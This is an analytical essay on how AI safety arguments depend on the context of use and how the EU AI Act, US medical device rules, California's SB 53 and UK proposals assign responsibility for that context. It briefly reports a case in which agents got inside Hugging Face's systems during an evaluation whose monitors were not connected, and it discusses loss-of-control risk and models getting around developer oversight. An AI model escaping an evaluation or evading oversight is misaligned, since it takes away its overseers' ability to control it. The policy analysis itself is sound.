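How quickly an indicator can show that a claim is false depends on the claim. One confirmed escape refutes a claim of isolation, but a claim about error rates needs many observations. Suppose the hospital's supplier changes the model without notice, and the share of letters in which it leaves out a medicine rises from 0.5 to 2 per cent. The pharmacists catch nine omissions in ten, and the hospital sets its threshold at six caught omissions in 400 letters, or about 15 days of letters at 27 a day. At the old rate, the pharmacists would catch 1.8 omissions on average and reach the threshold about 1 per cent of the time. At the new rate, they would catch 7.2 on average and reach it about 72 per cent of the time.

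The hospital would therefore probably notice the change, but only after about two weeks and eight faulty lists, of which the pharmacists would on average have missed one. A lower threshold would catch the change sooner but cause more false alarms. The delay may be acceptable for a tool whose lists a pharmacist checks, but not where the harm would be irreversible. Cârlan and colleagues acknowledge that the first version of the argument must still be right where the possible harm is severe.

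Indicators also cover only what somebody has thought to measure. OpenAI's monitors would have caught the agents, but nobody had connected the monitors to that evaluation. A dynamic case with the same gap would still have shown its claim as valid while the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

### What change does to a safety argument

Arguments scoped by context often stop holding, since every new tool, version or use can break a condition. But the conditions are listed, so the integrator knows what to watch and can see most of the changes. The main exception is a change to the model itself. An integrator can ask its supplier for advance notice of updates, continued access to the old version for a period, and a promise that a version name always refers to the same model. Without those terms, the integrator has to detect updates through their effects, as the hospital does.

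A threat-model argument holds through many of the same changes. A hospital starting to use a model for referral letters does not weaken the claim that the model cannot help to build a biological weapon. The argument can fail when people become able to do more with the model, through a better scaffold, further training or a new tool, or when the world changes, as when attackers find a way round a step that the argument treated as a bottleneck. These changes can happen anywhere, and the developer may hear of them late or never. Buhl and colleagues try to cover them in advance by allowing for a year of improvements, but the allowance also needs a trigger for a new case, such as a public scaffold that uses up the margin in three months. The developer can then restrict access while it writes the new case, unless it has published the weights.

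## Who must define the context under law and standards

The developer, the integrator or the regulator must say what a general-purpose model is for. Product safety laws usually give this job to the manufacturer, who states the product's purpose and is responsible for the product when people use it that way. Legislators have extended this arrangement to AI, and some parties now have duties they lack the information to meet.

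### Models and systems in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act defines models and systems separately in *Article 3*. An AI system is a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build it into many kinds of system. A general-purpose AI system, such as a chat assistant, is a product that is based on such a model and can itself serve many purposes. According to the European Commission, an AI agent typically counts as a system because it combines a model with some form of interface.

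Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a model or system and markets it under its own name. A system has an "intended purpose", which is the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as stated in the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. The definition of a general-purpose model does not include an intended purpose. The European Parliament's research service writes in *AI Act* (2025) that the law regulates systems according to the risks they pose and models according to their capabilities.

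Among AI systems, the Act places the heaviest duties on those it calls high-risk. Some are regulated products, or safety components of them, and need an outside assessment. Others have an intended purpose on a list that includes hiring and credit scoring. The provider decides whether its system qualifies, and national authorities supervise that decision.

"Intended purpose" comes from product safety law and fits a product like ChatGPT poorly, as CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* points out. Under the non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider that presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses would count as intending those uses too. If its advertising shows the system sorting job applications, a line in the terms of service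 excluding that use would not help.

A safety engineer who finds no context in a safety case concludes that it contains no proper claim. The Commission would instead assume the widest context that the provider's own materials support. The Commission's approach gives providers a strong reason to define the context, but the easiest way to do so is to rule out every high-risk use, which gives integrators little information beyond what the system is not for.

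### When a customer becomes the provider

Suppose a recruitment agency uses a general assistant that is not high-risk to rank job applicants. Under Article 25, the agency has changed the system's intended purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with the duties that follow. The assistant's original provider is no longer the provider of that system. A company also becomes a provider if it puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

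A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. It works much like a revalidation trigger, except that whoever makes the change also takes over responsibility for the safety argument.

The original provider has to help the new one. Under amendments that took effect in July 2026, this includes providing technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. An integrator could build much of a component safety case from this material. But the duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Under the draft guidelines, the maker of a general assistant would have to write much the same thing to keep its own product out of the high-risk class, so most makers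 presumably will. The agency would then have a provider's duties but no right under this provision to the information it needs.

Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to sign a written agreement on information and technical access with the supplier of its AI model. A supplier that has banned that use of its model can presumably refuse to sign. The exemption for free and open-source components does not cover general-purpose models, but it is hard to see how a developer could negotiate an agreement with everyone who downloads its weights.

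The agency has a stronger claim to information from the model's developer. Developers of general-purpose models must give integrators documents that describe the model's capabilities and limitations well enough for integrators to meet their own legal duties, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024). *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents, including the tasks the developer intends the model to perform, the kinds of system integrators can build with it, the acceptable use policies, and how the model interacts with outside software.

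These items resemble conditions of use but do not include test results or failure rates. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 53 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, the developer records its evaluation results in a separate file, which authorities can request. The recruitment agency cannot demand this evidence. It can argue that it cannot understand the model's limitations well without it, and since July 2026 it has been able to take such disputes to the Commission through the *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Developers of free and open-source models do not have to give integrators such documents, unless the model poses systemic risk.

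### Further training and the one-third rule

The Act does not settle who is responsible for a model after a customer trains it further, as the law firm Orrick notes in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). Under a rough test in the Commission's July 2025 guidance, the customer becomes the provider of a new model if the further training takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

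This test is easy to apply, but it measures training compute, while a safety argument needs to know how much the model's behaviour has changed. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the one-third threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. At the common estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training a trillion-parameter model on 3 million tokens would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of the threshold. In Anthropic's experiments, training on that many tokens of advice chats sharply reduced a model's misbehaviour. A customer might make a model's behaviour worse with as little training, and would take on no new duties as a model provider. The original developer would still be the provider of the modified model, whose behaviour it had never tested.

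### Threat scenarios for the most capable models

The Act places extra duties on providers of models with systemic risk. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has this risk. Article 3 ties the risk to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and to harm that can spread widely through products built on the model. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, report incidents and protect the models from cyberattack.

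The Commission's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how to do this. Signatories identify systemic risks and write scenarios describing how the model could lead to each one. They must include four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They then test the model against the scenarios and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

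So the Act takes the context approach to systems and the threat-model approach to models, which gives integrators and developers each the part they know best. The Code also requires signatories to consider some of a model's context, such as its access to tools, its number of users and the level of human oversight. A signatory's report to the Commission describes how people use the model and how they are expected to use it.

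A signatory must also decide who inside the company answers for each risk. The Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets this as four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance about it. Nobody has to do the corresponding work across companies, such as checking whether the developer's scenarios and an integrator's hazard analysis leave a gap between them.

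The two halves of the Act also have different timetables. The duties on models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The duties on listed high-risk uses were due to apply in August 2026, but legislators postponed them to 2 December 2027. They also postponed the duties on AI in regulated products, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. One reason for the delays was that the technical standards were not ready. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the Commission has not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

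Until December 2027, developers must give integrators documents meant to help them comply, but most integrators do not yet have the high-risk duties that would make them study those documents. An integrator that asks detailed questions now could find gaps in the documents while there is still time to fill them.

### Medical devices in the United States

American law also relies on the manufacturer's purpose. With some exceptions, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges intent objectively, from labels, advertising, the product's design and the circumstances of its sale. The same language model can therefore be part of a medical device sold by one company and part of an ordinary assistant sold by another.

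A company that makes no medical claims for a general assistant can usually stay outside American medical device rules, even if it knows that many people ask about their symptoms. The European Commission's draft guidelines are nearly the reverse, since a product with no stated purpose might fall into the high-risk class.

The FDA starts from a particular use when it considers products built on language models. In November 2025 it asked its digital health advisers about a hypothetical chatbot that a doctor prescribes to adults with major depression. It then asked what would change if people could get the chatbot without a prescription, or if the chatbot made the diagnosis itself. At the time, the agency had not authorised any mental health device based on generative AI. The evidence needed can depend on who else is involved in a patient's care, since a prescribing doctor can notice a suicidal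 patient whom the chatbot has misread.

The doctor also matters in the rules on software that advises clinicians. Congress excluded some of this software from the definition of a device, provided, among other conditions, that the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation. In January 2026 the FDA loosened its interpretation, saying it did not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Software that gives the same advice directly to patients does not qualify. The exemption therefore rests on the assumption that a competent doctor checks the advice, even when tired.

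Device makers can also ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes, so they don't have to apply again for each one. A company that rents its model from a developer can plan its own changes but not the developer's, so it might still have to make a new safety argument when the model version changes.

### Use inside the developer

These laws are a poor fit for a developer's use of its own models, because there is often no sale and no outside customer. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. Once a provider puts a system built on its own model into service, the model generally counts as being on the market. There is an exception for purely internal processes, but the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) confirms that it does not cover models with systemic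 risk. However, the rule on a company's own use concerns use in the Union, so an American developer that used such a model only in its American offices would probably fall outside the Act.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, explicitly covers developers' internal use of their models. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model they use internally gets around their oversight. They must review their safeguards before releasing a model or using it "extensively" internally. They must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of their risk assessments for internal use, normally every three months. When they release a model, they must state its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use.

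So California asks the developer to define both contexts but lets it decide how precisely. A developer could give the intended use as "writing code and answering questions", which rules out very little. The law also does not define when use becomes extensive, so a developer could run a trial with a few hundred engineers and argue that the review is not yet required.

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research organisation, describes this approach in *Trust but Verify* (2026). The state trusts companies to design and disclose their own practices because they have most of the expertise, and government bodies then verify the companies' claims. Carnegie sees the law mainly as a way to produce evidence for later policy, and thinks the level of detail required in companies' frameworks will help shape that policy. The level of detail matters for defining context because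 an official cannot verify an assessment of "internal use" without knowing which teams use the model and what it can access.

Carnegie names New York and Illinois as states that have adopted similar frameworks. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's law closely, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The shorter period is more useful when an incident shows that a boundary does not hold.

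The British government prefers to regulate AI at the point of use. The minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in April 2026 that this is right for "the vast majority of AI systems", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). As public policy, this context approach suits hospitals and banks, which already have regulators. But no comparable regulator supervises a developer's research, so a model that its developer uses only to build the next model has no obvious point of use at which to regulate it.

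Parliamentary committees have called for duties on AI developers. The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants developers, as well as the organisations that deploy AI, to have a duty of due diligence, as Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. These include insufficient controls on internal deployment, training and containment, a lack of safety evidence before release, and the absence of any power to halt a deployment. The committee recommends a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm and notes that the AI Security Institute relies on voluntary cooperation.

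The committee gives the government the task of deciding what risks society should accept. This division is sensible because a regulator rarely knows enough to describe how a company uses its model, and a company should not choose the level of risk that other people bear. DeepMind's safety case needed both a description of the deployment and a definition of severe harm. Under the committee's approach, the company would write only the description.

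### Standards written for narrow systems

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) states that most standards for managing AI risk date from before general-purpose models. Under these standards, as in safety engineering, an organisation should begin by defining the system's application, operating conditions and boundaries. The paper reviews each stage of risk management for unresolved problems and identifies several in this first step.

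ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, suggests that each organisation work out its role, such as producer, provider or customer, but one organisation can have several. Google and Microsoft are each both a producer and a provider, and a customer that trains a model further is partly a producer too. There is also no standard way to list the components that a system depends on, or to divide responsibility where one company's part meets another's. Ziosi and colleagues expect blind spots at these interfaces. Industrial suppliers use safety manuals and application conditions at such interfaces.

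The general safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 calls for stating the intended use, and safety practice also requires considering foreseeable misuse. But methods for anticipating misuse of general-purpose models are immature, and most organisations do not list possible misuses systematically.

Legal categories can help a company decide what to examine, but Ziosi and colleagues warn that companies may game the definitions to reduce their burden. The AI Act's opt-out for providers that exclude high-risk uses could let them do this legally.

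The missing context also affects the next step, deciding how much risk to accept. American aviation rules limit failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable. Both limits apply to a known machine in a known setting. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, and Ziosi and colleagues argue that safeguards are harder to justify and calibrate when nobody has tied them to a concrete accident. Some developers measure only the risk a model adds to a baseline, such as rival models already on sale. If the baseline rises with each release, the total risk can grow while every developer reports a small addition.

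Ziosi and colleagues name who should work on each problem but do not propose solutions. They say regulators, upstream and downstream developers, supply-chain experts and standards bodies should work on where to draw boundaries. With so many parties involved, each can reasonably wait for another to begin.

### Duties without the information

In each of the following cases, the party with the duty depends on somebody else for part of the answer.

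| Party | What it has to do | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a systemic-risk model in the EU | Write scenarios for severe harm | What integrators and attackers will connect to the model |
| Maker of a general assistant, under the draft EU guidelines | Exclude high-risk uses consistently, or answer for them | What its customers do with the assistant |
| Company that gives an assistant a high-risk purpose in the EU | Meet all of a provider's duties | How the assistant fails, if its maker ruled out the use |
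| American device maker using a rented model | Show that the device is safe for its intended use | What the developer changed in a new version |
| California officials | Verify claims about internal use | Which teams use a model, with what permissions |

The third case would be fairly easy to improve. A company that has banned a use can fairly object to supporting customers who ignore the ban, especially by giving them access for testing. But a list of known failure modes is easy to share once written, and it would also help integrators with permitted uses. If Annex XII required every model developer to provide such a list, the recruitment agency would have it before choosing the model, whatever the maker of the assistant had put in its terms.

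The first case is harder, because much of the missing information does not exist when the developer writes its scenarios. A law can make integrators report what they have built and what has gone wrong, so that the developer can revise the scenarios later. These steps would do little about copies that people have already downloaded.
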